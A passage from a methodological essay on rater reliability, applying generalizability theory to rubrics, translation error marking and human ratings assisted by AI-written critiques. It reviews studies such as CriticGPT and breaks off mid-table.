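The evidence from education is mixed. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) summarizes a 2007 review of rubric research by Jonsson and Svingby, which found that most assessments fell short of acceptable reliability. It also cites a later review by Brookhart and Chen, who concluded that rubrics can give reliable results if the criteria and level descriptions are clear and the raters have enough training. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) found that rubrics tend to lead raters to a relatively common interpretation of students' work. These conclusions are compatible because a rubric can reduce disagreement but still leave too much to support a decision about one student or one output.

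Reviews give less guidance on which kind of rubric to use. Brookhart (2018), in *Appropriate Criteria*, found no relationship between the type or quality of a rubric and the results of the studies that used it. But every study reported positive outcomes, so there were no failures to compare them with, which makes it hard to tell which rubric features matter.

Jönsson and Balan ran an experiment in which 24 teachers graded four Swedish 12-year-olds, each of whom had written four texts in English. Thirteen teachers graded the texts one at a time during a semester and then gave each pupil an overall grade. The other 11 received all the texts at once and gave only the overall grade.

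| | Grading each text first | Overall grade only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the overall grade | 66% | 46% |
| Cohen's kappa | .60 | .41 |
| Rank correlation | .97 | .94 |

The teachers who first graded each text agreed much more often on the exact grade, but both groups ranked the pupils almost identically, so the improvement was mainly in agreement about severity. The first group also worked with the texts over a whole semester, and the extra time may have helped. Jönsson and Balan call the first method "analytic", but the teachers split the work by assignment, so the result is only weak evidence about splitting a judgment into criteria.

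The AP Chinese study offers a more direct comparison, because its two human raters gave every essay an overall score and separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use. The variance components in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* give the following generalizability coefficients for one rater and essays on a single task:

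| Score | Stories | Email replies |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | .75 | .85 |
| Task completion | .77 | .87 |
| Delivery | .71 | .90 |
| Language use | .73 | .89 |

The separate scores were slightly more reliable for email replies, but two of the three were slightly less reliable for stories. With only two raters and 30 students, these differences are too small to show which format is more reliable. The raters also chose the overall score first, so it may have influenced the other three.

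### Agreement between people and models

Huynh and colleagues also tested whether editing a rubric brings AI raters closer to human ones. They gave the edited rubrics only to two AI raters from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and compared the results with existing human scores. The figures therefore measure how well a model reproduces people's rankings. No person used the edited rubrics, so the study can't show whether people would agree more with one another under them.

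For school essays, the edits to the analytic rubric added background information and three example essays with human scores, and had the model score each criterion in a separate request. The effect differed between the models. On word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau with the human scores rose from 0.439 when it scored all the criteria in one request to 0.554 with the full set of edits. Llama's tau was 0.547 when it scored the criteria separately, and adding the background information and examples lowered it to 0.507.

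Some of the better agreement may come from imitation, because example essays with human scores show a model how particular raters use the scale, including any bias they share.

Separate requests made the biggest difference for the yes-or-no questions about AI responses:

| Agreement with human scores (tau) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| One request per question | 0.464 | 0.445 |
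| One overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |

When the models received all the questions at once, their answers leaned heavily towards yes. But even when asked in separate requests, the detailed questions did not produce better agreement than the overall score. The comparison is rough because the first two rows use the human experts' yes-or-no answers and the third uses their overall scores.

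### Marking errors in translations

Research on machine translation has the most experience with error marking. Its leading taxonomy is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which Lommel and colleagues proposed in 2014. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, describe the procedure. A professional translator compares the original with the translation and highlights each span of text that contains an error. The translator then picks a category from a hierarchy, such as "Accuracy/Mistranslation" or "Fluency/Grammar", and marks the error as major or minor. The translator doesn't give a score. A formula adds up the errors, mainly according to their severity:

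penalty = 1 × number of minor errors + 5 × number of major errors

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) note in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that these weights have a few exceptions. A translation with three minor errors and one major error usually gets a penalty of 8. If the translator reclassifies the major error as minor, the penalty drops to 4.

Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves out the error categories. Annotators highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, then score the translation from 0 to 100 with those errors in mind. ESA is faster than MQM, and according to Zouhar and colleagues it doesn't require experts, because annotators don't have to learn a taxonomy.

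Without the error categories, a developer can no longer tell whether a system mistranslates words or writes clumsy sentences, but a score that depends mainly on severity changes little.

Zouhar and colleagues tested ESA on translations from English to German. The correlation between two annotators was 0.376 for scores they gave directly and 0.327 for scores calculated from their marks with the MQM formula, so the annotators' own weighing of the errors was at least as consistent as the formula here. Annotators' correlations with their own earlier ratings were lower, at 0.222 and 0.282. People should agree with themselves at least as well as with others, so these figures are probably too low by chance. Still, they suggest that much of the disagreement came from inconsistency rather than lasting differences of opinion.

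### Four disagreements about one error

Two raters who mark errors can disagree about whether there is an error, where it is, what kind it is and how severe it is. These disagreements affect the score very differently. With the MQM weights, two raters of the file function might differ as follows:

| Disagreement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an error | Marks the path test as major | Marks nothing | 5 and 0 |
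| Where it is | Marks the second line | Marks the first two lines | 5 and 5 |
| What kind it is | Security | Faulty logic | 5 and 5 |
| How severe it is | Major | Minor | 5 and 1 |

Raters can disagree about where an error is or which category it belongs to and still give identical scores. The scores can therefore be reliable even when agreement on the marks is low, but high agreement on the scores doesn't show that the categories are useful for diagnosis.

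Riley and colleagues measured agreement on both marks and scores among professional translators who marked news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. Agreement on the marks was only 0.31 to 0.35 in character F1, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical marks and gives half credit where two people mark the same character with different severities. On the scores, two translators agreed in 53% to 58% of cases about whether one translation of a sentence was better than, worse than or equal to another.

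Character F1 combines disagreement about whether an error exists, where it is and how severe it is. Another task in the study partly separates these. Translators reviewed finished sets of marks without knowing which were their own and which were a colleague's, and could delete, change or add marks. The ranges cover the two language pairs.

| Per 100 existing marks | Reviewing their own | Reviewing a colleague's |
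|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10–11 | 21–25 |
| Changed the location, category or severity | 6–8 | 12–13 |
| Added | 30–41 | 55–59 |

Most of the disagreement was about whether there was an error. For every 100 marks by a colleague, translators deleted or added about 75 to 85 and changed the details of only 12 or 13. They also added many marks when reviewing their own work, which suggests that they had missed errors the first time. Clearer category definitions would not have helped with that, but a second look did. The table may understate disagreement, since a reviewer can easily accept a doubtful mark that is already there.

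Changes in severity affect the score more than the number of changed marks suggests. In Zouhar and colleagues' data, 37% of the errors that annotators marked without AI help were major, and with the usual weights these account for 75% of the total penalty. Changing one major error to minor has the same effect on the score as deleting four minor errors. In one of their examples, a German translation of "Will not buy Mr. Coffee again" turns the brand name into "Mr. Kaffee". A model had marked an error in the sentence as major, and an annotator changed it to minor. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so the guidelines need a rule for such cases.

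An investigator can separate the four disagreements in a study of AI outputs by first matching marks that overlap or clearly refer to the same fault. Unmatched marks show disagreement about whether there is an error. For matched marks, the investigator can calculate agreement on location, category and severity separately. These three figures describe only errors that both raters found, which are probably the more obvious ones.

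### Several scores for one output

Analytic scoring and error categories both give each output several scores. Multivariate generalizability theory estimates the variance components of each score, as an ordinary G-study does, and also the covariances between scores. A positive covariance between the universe scores for accuracy and style means that accurate outputs also tend to be well written. The scoring criteria, like the error categories, are a fixed facet.

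Suppose the universe scores for accuracy and for style each have a variance of 0.40, with a covariance of 0.10. Raters agree fairly well on accuracy, so one rater's error variance is 0.20, but it is 0.60 for style. Assume for now that the two errors are unrelated. For the average of the two scores:

universe-score variance = (0.40 + 0.40 + 2 × 0.10) / 4 = 0.25

error variance = (0.20 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.20

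| | Accuracy | Style | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe-score variance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Error variance, one rater | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Generalizability coefficient, one rater | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.556 |
| Generalizability coefficient, four raters | 0.889 | 0.727 | 0.833 |

The average is less reliable than accuracy alone, although it has the same error variance, because accuracy and style are only weakly correlated (0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25). An output that scores well on one often scores only moderately on the other, so the averages are closer together than the accuracy scores are. If the two were perfectly correlated, the covariance would be 0.40 and the coefficient of the average would be 0.667.

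An investigator could raise the coefficient to 0.632 by giving accuracy twice the weight of style, or to 0.667 by dropping style. Neither change makes any rater more consistent, and dropping style would make the score a worse measure of overall quality if style is part of quality.

The AP Chinese study used this method with the two task types, stories and email replies, as the separate scores. For the human raters' overall scores, the students' universe scores on the two task types had a covariance of 0.302, or a correlation of 0.80. Students who told stories well usually wrote good emails, but the two abilities were not identical. The errors in the two scores were also related, with a covariance of 0.028 between the student-by-rater effects. A rater who was unusually generous to a student's stories tended to be generous to the same student's emails.

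### Halo

Related errors are a particular risk when one person scores several criteria. Halo is the tendency for a single impression to influence the scores on every criterion. A rater impressed by the tidy layout of the file function may also give it a high mark for security. Huynh and colleagues mention the reverse case, where a rater who has decided that a text is poor gives it low scores on everything.

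Halo makes scores look more consistent while making them less reliable. Suppose it adds a covariance of 0.10 between the errors in the example above, and nothing else changes. The error variance of the average rises to (0.20 + 0.60 + 2 × 0.10) / 4 = 0.25.

| | Without halo | With halo |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the universe scores | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Covariance of one rater's errors | 0 | 0.10 |
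| Generalizability coefficient of the average | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Cronbach's alpha across the two criteria | 0.222 | 0.400 |

Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently several items measure the same thing, nearly doubles here because one rater's accuracy and style scores now rise and fall together. An investigator who calculated alpha from a single rater's form would think the scores had improved. But the generalizability coefficient falls because another rater will have a different first impression.

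Comparing covariances within and between raters gives a measure of halo. In the example with halo, accuracy and style scores have a covariance of 0.20 when they come from the same rater, but 0.10 when they come from two different raters scoring the same outputs, because the two raters don't share an impression. The difference of 0.10 is the halo. Having different people score each criterion would prevent these errors from being related, but it takes more raters.

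This comparison can't detect a halo that all the raters share. If neat formatting impresses everyone, it raises the covariance between raters too, so the halo looks like a real relationship between accuracy and style. A critique that opens with a harsh overall verdict could create a shared halo in the same way.

AI raters seem to show something like a halo effect. Their agreement with people rose from about 0.17 to about 0.45 when each yes-or-no question had its own request. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to a form of confirmation bias, but a general tendency to answer yes when given a long list of questions could also explain it.

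### Rare error categories

A taxonomy with ten categories has ten universe-score variances and 45 covariances, and there are often too few errors to estimate them. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, annotators working without AI help marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, with segments typically about 18 words long. If those errors were spread evenly over ten categories, each category would appear about once in 22 segments, and nearly all the counts would be zero.

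When most counts are zero, percentage agreement is high even if people mark categories at random. Two people who each marked a category at random in 5% of outputs would agree on 90.5% of the outputs, mostly because neither had marked it.

Rarity also lowers the generalizability coefficient, even if the raters are just as skilled. Suppose they find half of the outputs that contain a given kind of error and wrongly mark 5% of the outputs that don't.

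| | Error in 40% of outputs | Error in 5% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 74% | 88% |
| Generalizability coefficient, one rater | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Raters needed for a coefficient of 0.80 | 11 | 24 |

The raters work equally well in both columns, but when the error is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the marks and there is less real variation between outputs to detect. Estimates for rare errors are also imprecise. In a study of 60 outputs, an error that occurs in 5% of them would appear in about three, so one unusual output could change the result considerably.

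The simplest remedy is to combine related categories, which is easy when they are arranged in a hierarchy. For example, an analyst can count all accuracy errors together instead of separating mistranslations from omissions. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the ratings, because otherwise they could try many groupings and report the most reliable one.

Combining categories works poorly when a rare error matters a great deal, as a security flaw does. The investigator can instead include more outputs that are likely to have the flaw. This makes the estimates of the variance components more precise, but the coefficient will apply only to that mixture of outputs. In the example above, a sample in which 40% of outputs have the flaw would give a coefficient of 0.27, about twice the value for ordinary use, where only 5% have it.

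## Separating the critique's effect from the quality of the output

When several raters read the same critique of an output, they may agree more because they understand the output better, or because they all repeat the critique's mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator has to compare raters who read the same critique with raters who read different ones.

### Four parts of the effect

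Critiques can change ratings in four ways, each with its own measure:

| Part of the effect | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average score | Average assisted rating minus average unassisted rating | Critiques mention bugs that raters would have missed, and scores fall by 0.8 points on average |
| Change in how well raters tell outputs apart | Output variance with critiques, compared with output variance without them | Scores fall a long way for faulty code and hardly at all for correct code |
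| Change in rater disagreement | Rater variance and remainder with critiques, compared with the same components without them | Raters consider the same list of faults, so their scores for an output are closer together |
| Critique variance | Differences between the readers of different critiques of the same output | One critique of the file function describes the faulty path test and another leaves it out |

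The shift in scores will usually differ between outputs, so critiques can also change the ranking. Its variance across outputs is:

variance of the shift = unassisted output variance + assisted output variance − 2 × covariance

Suppose the output variance is 0.50 both with and without critiques, and the two sets of output effects have a correlation of 0.60, which makes their covariance 0.30. The variance of the shift is then 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.40, which gives a standard deviation of 0.63 points. Some outputs have lost much more than the average and others have gained. Someone who compared only the two output variances would conclude that critiques did not change how raters see the outputs. The combined mixed model of all 960 ratings provides the correlation needed for this check.

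### Why a shared critique raises agreement

An assisted score has one more part than an unassisted score:

assisted score = grand mean + output effect + rater effect + critique effect + remainder

The output effect is now the output's average score over all acceptable raters and all critiques the critic might write about it. The critique effect is the average score from readers of one particular critique minus that overall average. Suppose the file function would average 3.4 over all of a critic's possible critiques. Readers of a critique that describes the faulty path test give it 2.6 on average, so that critique has an effect of −0.8. Readers of a critique that mentions only the error message give it 4.2 on average, an effect of +0.8.

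Now take two raters who score the same outputs and read the same critique of each one. The covariance of their scores measures how far the scores rise and fall together from one output to the next. A rater's severity adds nothing to it, because severity is the same for every output. The remainders add nothing either, provided that the raters work independently. The two raters have only the output effect and the critique effect in common, and these are uncorrelated because the critique effects average zero for every output. Therefore:

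covariance, same critique = output variance + critique variance

If the two raters read different critiques of each output, written in separate runs, they have only the output effect in common:

covariance, different critiques = output variance

A study in which everyone reads the same critique can estimate only the sum of the two variances. The critique variance then counts as a real difference between outputs, just as a single essay topic's interaction with the writers does in Brennan's "problem of one". The agreement between raters, measured by the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, is:

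apparent coefficient = (output variance + critique variance) / (output variance + critique variance + remainder)

The generalizability coefficient has the same denominator, but only the output variance in the numerator.

### Two cases with the same agreement

The invented figures below show how misleading the apparent coefficient can be. They leave out rater severity.

| | Unassisted | Assisted, case A | Assisted, case B |
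|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Critique variance | – | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Remainder | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Apparent coefficient if all raters share a critique | 0.455 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Generalizability coefficient, one rater | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.636 |

In both cases, agreement rises from 0.455 to 0.682 when raters get critiques. In case A, none of this is an improvement, because a critique variance of 0.25 has replaced 0.25 of the remainder. The score now depends less on who rates the output and more on which critique they read. In case B, most of the increase is real, in that the outputs' average scores are further apart whichever critique people read.

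With one critique per output, both cases would give a covariance of 0.75 and a remainder of 0.35, so adding raters or outputs would not help to distinguish them. Comparing assisted with unassisted ratings would not help either. Subtracting the unassisted covariance from the assisted one gives 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 in both cases. This is the correct critique variance for case A but five times the correct value for case B, where the output variance has also grown.

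Anyone who takes the apparent coefficient at face value will also expect too much from averaging. With a coefficient of 0.682, the standard formula for the average of several raters gives 0.896 for four raters, but in case A, four raters who share a critique reach only 0.597. The formula assumes that different raters' errors are unrelated, and sharing a critique makes their errors correlated.

Error bars have the same problem. In case A, the spread among four ratings based on one critique suggests a standard error of √(0.35 / 4) = 0.30 points, once the scores are adjusted for severity. The actual standard error is √(0.25 + 0.35 / 4) = 0.58. A nominal 95% interval based on the first figure would contain the output's universe score only about 68% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a similar failure with AI raters.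 When Messing calculated 95% intervals for the ideology ratings in the usual way, ignoring the choice of instructions and judge, they were right only 49% of the time. Including those sources of error raised the figure to 93%.

Some published studies have only one critique per output and cannot add another. In such cases, Brennan suggests reporting the lowest and highest possible values, because a vague answer to a meaningful question is better than a precise answer to an unimportant one. If pilots with similar critics have found critique variances between 0.05 and 0.25, a study with a covariance of 0.75 and a remainder of 0.35 could report a generalizability coefficient between 0.455 and 0.636. Without such evidence, the coefficient could be anywhere from 0 to 0.682.

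### Examiners who saw a colleague's marks

Studies of AI-suggested labels have found that shared suggestions raise agreement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), all five annotators agreed in 8% of cases without help and in 38% when an AI model had filled in the labels beforehand. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators with shared suggestions agreed more with one another but hardly any more with a consensus of six people. British examination boards studied the closely related question of whether a second examiner should see the first one's marks and comments much earlier.

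Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Removing these made a considerable difference to how well the examiners agreed, but the two halves contained different scripts, which might have differed in how hard they were to mark. Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, avoided this problem by using the same 100 scripts for both conditions in each of two subjects, English and Business Studies. In each subject, 16 examiners marked clean copies independently. Others worked in pairs, with the second examiner able to see the first one's marks and comments. There were eight pairs in English and seven in Business Studies, where one examiner dropped out.

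In English, four of the eight pairs had correlations above 0.92 and two more had correlations above 0.87. For comparison, one of the highest average correlations between an examiner and all the others in that group was 0.83. If the closer agreement had come from better marking, a pair's average mark should have been closer to the right mark. Fearnley used the marks of a senior examiner who worked independently as the standard, and calculated how much closer to it the average of two examiners was than a single examiner's mark:

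| How the pairs worked | English, gain in marks out of 54 | Business Studies, gain in marks out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Second examiner saw the first one's marks | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Independently, in matched pairs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Independently, in random pairs | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The pairs in the top row agreed best and gained least from averaging, as the shared-critique derivation predicts. If a second examiner copied the first, the average would be no better than the first mark alone. The matched pairs are the fairest comparison for the top row, because Fearnley matched the top-row pairs too, using the examiners' past consistency and severity. All the gains are small, and different people took part in the two conditions, so chance may explain some of the difference.

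Experience may not protect a rater from this influence. Another senior examiner in English saw two examiners' marks before marking. That person's marks correlated at 0.92 and 0.96 with theirs, but at only 0.86 with the marks of the senior examiner who had worked independently.

Vidal Rodeiro's *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* also found closer agreement in English and Classical Greek when the second examiner could see the first one's marks. It suggests that the second examiner may have made good use of the first one's comments or may have been swayed by the marks. Agreement alone can't show which happened. Critiques of AI outputs may influence raters less than a colleague's marks do, since a critique usually doesn't contain a score.

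### Estimating critique variance

The two covariances derived above lead directly to an estimate:

critique variance = covariance, same critique − covariance, different critiques

In case A this is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and in case B it is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05. The calculation doesn't use the unassisted ratings, so it is correct even if critiques also change the output variance.

To estimate the covariances, the investigator first removes each rater's severity by subtracting the rater's average assisted score from each of their assisted scores. The investigator then multiplies the two adjusted scores in every pair of ratings of the same output. The average product for pairs with the same critique estimates one covariance, and the average for pairs with different critiques estimates the other.

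Suppose four raters of the file function have these adjusted scores:

| Critique | Adjusted scores of its two readers |
|---|---|
| A, which describes the faulty path test | −1.6 and −1.2 |
| B, which leaves it out | 0.3 and 0.1 |

The two pairs with the same critique have products of 1.92 and 0.03, an average of 0.975. The four pairs with different critiques have products of −0.48, −0.16, −0.36 and −0.12, an average of −0.28. The difference is 1.255, which is high because the two critiques led their readers to very different scores. If an output's two critiques described the same faults, its difference would be near zero or even negative. The study's estimate is the average of these differences over all outputs.

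In the 960-rating design, each output has two same-critique pairs and four different-critique pairs under each rubric, for totals of 240 and 480 pairs. The mixed model for assisted ratings does an equivalent calculation and also allows for overlapping panels. Its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.06 in case A and 0.03 in case B. Estimates would usually fall between 0.13 and 0.37 in case A and between 0 and 0.10 in case B, so the study could distinguish the two cases.

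The change in output variance is harder to measure. In case B it rises by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70, and with 60 outputs the standard error of that rise is between 0.09 and 0.18. The standard error is at the lower end if critiques leave the ranking of the outputs nearly unchanged, because the same unusual outputs then affect both estimates. An investigator could therefore have good evidence that critique variance is low and still be unsure whether critiques help raters tell outputs apart.

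Assigning critiques to readers at random keeps other shared influences out of the estimate. If the two readers of critique A work in one team and the readers of critique B work in another, the difference between the covariances will also include the effects of anything else that teammates have in common.

The estimate also captures only the average response to a critique. If one reader of critique A accepts everything in it and the other ignores it, the difference between their reactions becomes part of the remainder. Critique variance can therefore be low either because the critiques are similar or because raters pay little attention to them. To tell which, the investigator can check whether the critiques of each output list the same faults.

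### Choosing the number of raters and critiques

Once the investigator has the components, a D-study can predict the reliability of other designs. If each critique has the same number of readers, and each rater scores an output once:

relative error variance = critique variance / number of critiques + remainder / number of ratings

More raters reduce only the part of the error that comes from the remainder. The generalizability coefficients are:

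| Ratings of each output | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Four raters, one critique | 0.597 | 0.836 |
| Four raters, two critiques | 0.702 | 0.862 |
| Four raters, four critiques | 0.769 | 0.875 |
| Eight raters, one critique | 0.630 | 0.882 |
| Unlimited raters, one critique | 0.667 | 0.933 |
| Four raters, no critique | 0.769 | 0.769 |

In case A, the coefficient for raters who share one critique cannot exceed 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25) = 0.667, however many raters there are. Four raters without a critique reach 0.769. Four raters who each see a different critique also reach 0.769, because the critique variance and the remainder add up to 0.60, the same as the unassisted remainder. Critiques in case A therefore don't improve reliability even in the best design, and they reduce it when raters share them. They could still be useful if they helped raters find real faults, which the coefficient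 doesn't measure.

Case B is much more favourable. Four assisted raters, each with their own critique, reach a coefficient of 0.875, which would take nine unassisted raters to match. If the four share one critique, the coefficient falls only to 0.836.

For a fixed number of ratings, giving each rater a different critique always produces the highest coefficient. But that design can't be used to estimate the critique variance, because no two raters read the same critique. Raters in a pilot should therefore share critiques, for example with two critiques split among four assisted raters per output. If the pilot shows substantial critique variance, each rater in the main study should get a different critique.

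A single text merged from four critiques would probably miss fewer faults than any one of them. But if every rater read that text, they would all share whatever mistakes remained in it, and the study could not measure the effect of those mistakes. To measure it, the investigator would need at least two merged texts per output, each made from different critiques.

The cost of human ratings also favours extra critiques. If a rating again takes fifty minutes and raters earn $60 an hour, a rating costs $50, while a critique might cost 50 cents. That is probably an overestimate, since the short AI judgments in Messing's safety data cost a small fraction of a cent each, though a long critique by a leading model costs far more than that. Reading a critique may not change rating time much. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not the scripts carried a colleague's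 comments, although some had expected the comments to speed them up.

| Design, per output | Cost | Coefficient in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Four raters, one critique | $200.50 | 0.597 |
| Four raters, four critiques | $202.00 | 0.769 |
| Eight raters, one critique | $400.50 | 0.630 |

Adding three critiques per output costs $1.50 and raises the coefficient by 0.17, while adding four raters costs $200 and raises it by 0.03. For a training set of 1,000 outputs, the extra critiques would cost $1,500 and the extra raters $200,000.

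The textbook chapter *Reliability* treats such decisions as an optimization problem, in which the investigator looks for the highest coefficient that a budget allows. For raters and critiques, the solution is:

best number of raters per critique = √((cost of a critique / cost of a rating) × (remainder / critique variance))

With a 50-cent critique, the formula gives 0.12 in case A and 0.26 in case B. Any result below one means raters should not share critiques. Sharing makes sense only when critiques are expensive, for example if a programmer spends 25 minutes checking each one before raters see it. A critique then costs $25.50, and the formula gives 0.85 in case A and 1.9 in case B. In case A, each rater should still have a separate critique, but in case B, two raters should share each one.

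### Blind spots and other hidden facets

Having several critiques per output doesn't remove the mistakes that a critic makes every time. Suppose a critic always overlooks symbolic links. None of its critiques of the file function will mention that weakness, and all the raters may score the function too high, whichever critique they read. Raters with different critiques then share the error, so it counts as output variance. The coefficients for cases A and B therefore apply only to other critiques by the same critic.

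A second critic can reveal some of these errors. Suppose that, of the output variance of 0.50 in case A, 0.40 would remain with any suitable critic and 0.10 reflects how this critic in particular treats each output. Pairs of raters would then have three levels of covariance:

| What two raters of an output read | Covariance |
|---|---|
| The same critique | 0.75 |
| Different critiques by the same critic | 0.50 |
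| Critiques by different critics | 0.40 |

The drop from 0.75 to 0.50 is the critique variance, as before. The drop from 0.50 to 0.40 is the variance of the critic-by-output interaction, which counts as error if the investigator wants to generalize over critics. With four raters, each given their own critique, the generalizability coefficient is then 0.615 if all the critiques come from one critic, 0.667 if they come from two, and 0.696 if they come from four. A study with a single critic would report 0.769.

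An investigator can also hide critique variance by accident. Many people set a model's temperature to zero to make its answers consistent. A critic set this way writes nearly the same critique every time, so the estimated critique variance will be close to zero. The critic still makes mistakes, but it repeats them in every critique of an output. In case A, the study would report an output variance of 0.75 and a coefficient of 0.682, as if everyone had read one critique. Kishore gives a similar warning about AI raters, since a low temperature makes repeated runs agree without reducing differences between models or between wordings of the instructions. Kishore adds that nearly identical wordings conceal error. The critiques in a G-study should therefore vary as much as they would in actual use, which may mean rewording the critic's instructions as well as running it twice.

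Brennan compares this kind of narrowing to the "reliability-validity paradox" that Michael Kane discussed in 1982, where the coefficient rises because it covers fewer conditions.

The critic's training is another hidden facet. Brennan points out that an essay-scoring program's results can't be separated from the particular set of essays used to train it, and recommends testing the program again after training it on other sets. A developer could do the same by training two critics with the same method on different samples of data. If raters rank the outputs differently with each critic, the scores depend on an arbitrary choice of training examples. The critic's version matters too, since a coefficient from last year's critic may not hold for this year's. Kishore advises recording version identifiers and dates of access because companies update their models without notice.

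Critique variance matters less when the scores are used to compare models, because the mistakes of individual critiques partly cancel out over many outputs, but a critic's consistent preferences don't. If a critic is too harsh on one model's coding style and lowers its scores by 0.3 points on average, the error will be 0.3 points whether there are 60 outputs or 6,000. More outputs only narrow the error bars around the wrong value. This happened in Messing's simulations, where the confidence intervals of benchmarks with a single judge and a single wording became less trustworthy as the number of items grew.

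Adding critics has a limit too, because models trained on overlapping data can share blind spots. If every critic overlooks symbolic links, a comparison between critics will not reveal the problem, and unassisted raters may overlook them as well. For this the investigator needs outputs with known errors. One way to get them is to take correct code, plant a fault in a copy, and have different raters score the two versions. Invented results might look like this:

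| Average score | Correct version | Faulty version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| With critiques | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Here, critiques help raters notice the fault, since the difference between the versions' scores grows from 0.2 to 1.7 points. They also lower the correct version's score by 0.9 points, which suggests that some of the criticism was false or exaggerated. If the difference had stayed at 0.2, both the critics and the raters would have missed the fault, no matter how high the generalizability coefficient was. The results apply only to the kinds of fault the investigator plants, so these should resemble the faults that models make.

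## What experiments with assisted raters have found

In an early OpenAI experiment with planted flaws, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to summarize one aspect of a long text, such as the setting of a story. These writers also produced a misleading summary with a flaw that was hard to spot, and recorded the flaw. Other people then looked for flaws in these summaries and in ones written by a model.

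### More faults and lower ratings

Two raters judged each summary, one with critiques and one without. Both listed every fault they could find and gave an overall rating from 1 to 7. The assisted rater saw up to eight critiques written by the model, ranked by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could copy any of them into their list with a click.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
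|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which the rater found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The results on planted flaws are the best evidence that critiques helped, because the right answer was known in advance. The gain of 18 percentage points is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. The drop in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 is harder to interpret, because some of it may reflect criticism that the summaries did not deserve. Assisted raters listed more faults, and about the same share were valid, so the number of invalid faults also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

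The experiment measures the shift in the average rating but reveals little about variance. Each summary had one assisted rater, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critiques from that rater's own opinion of the summary. Saunders and colleagues also trained the critic on critiques from the same group of raters, so its critiques may reflect some of those raters' habits.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the output alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" outputs.

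These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only outputs that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" outputs in general. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the outputs, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, and the assisted reviewers would have downgraded no more outputs than the unassisted ones. A fair test would give the same flagged outputs to other raters without the critiques. The 24% does show that a critic can direct reviewers to outputs that deserve a second look, if the reviewers were right to agree with it.

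### Critiques of code

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write reviews of code, starting from a draft by CriticGPT. The contractors often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. On code with previously caught bugs, judges preferred these joint reviews to unassisted human reviews 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the human ones about as often (63%). The joint reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the unassisted human reviews, so the contractors removed some of the critic's false claims and accepted others.

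Most of these experiments measured the quality of reviews, on the assumption that better reviews lead to better ratings. One tested the judgments directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Giving them a critique of each solution did not significantly change their accuracy.

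McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but produced only one critique of each solution, using an early version of the critic without the search procedure that later improved its critiques. The result is weak evidence about today's critics, which are far more capable. The experiment is still a good example of a test that doesn't depend on agreement between raters, since contractors who all chose the failing solution would have agreed perfectly and still been wrong.

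In the main experiments, contractors who planted a bug had to check that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. Separate critiques of the same code therefore often differed in whether they mentioned the bug, and two raters who read different critiques could easily give the code very different scores. Because the bugs were selected this way, a G-study that used only them would overestimate critique variance for ordinary code.

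### Higher agreement with the same marks

Assistance raised agreement most clearly in the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues. A system based on GPT-4 marked possible errors in German translations before professional translators saw them. The translators could delete, change or add marks before scoring each translation from 0 to 100. The table shows correlations between ratings of the same translations.

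| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
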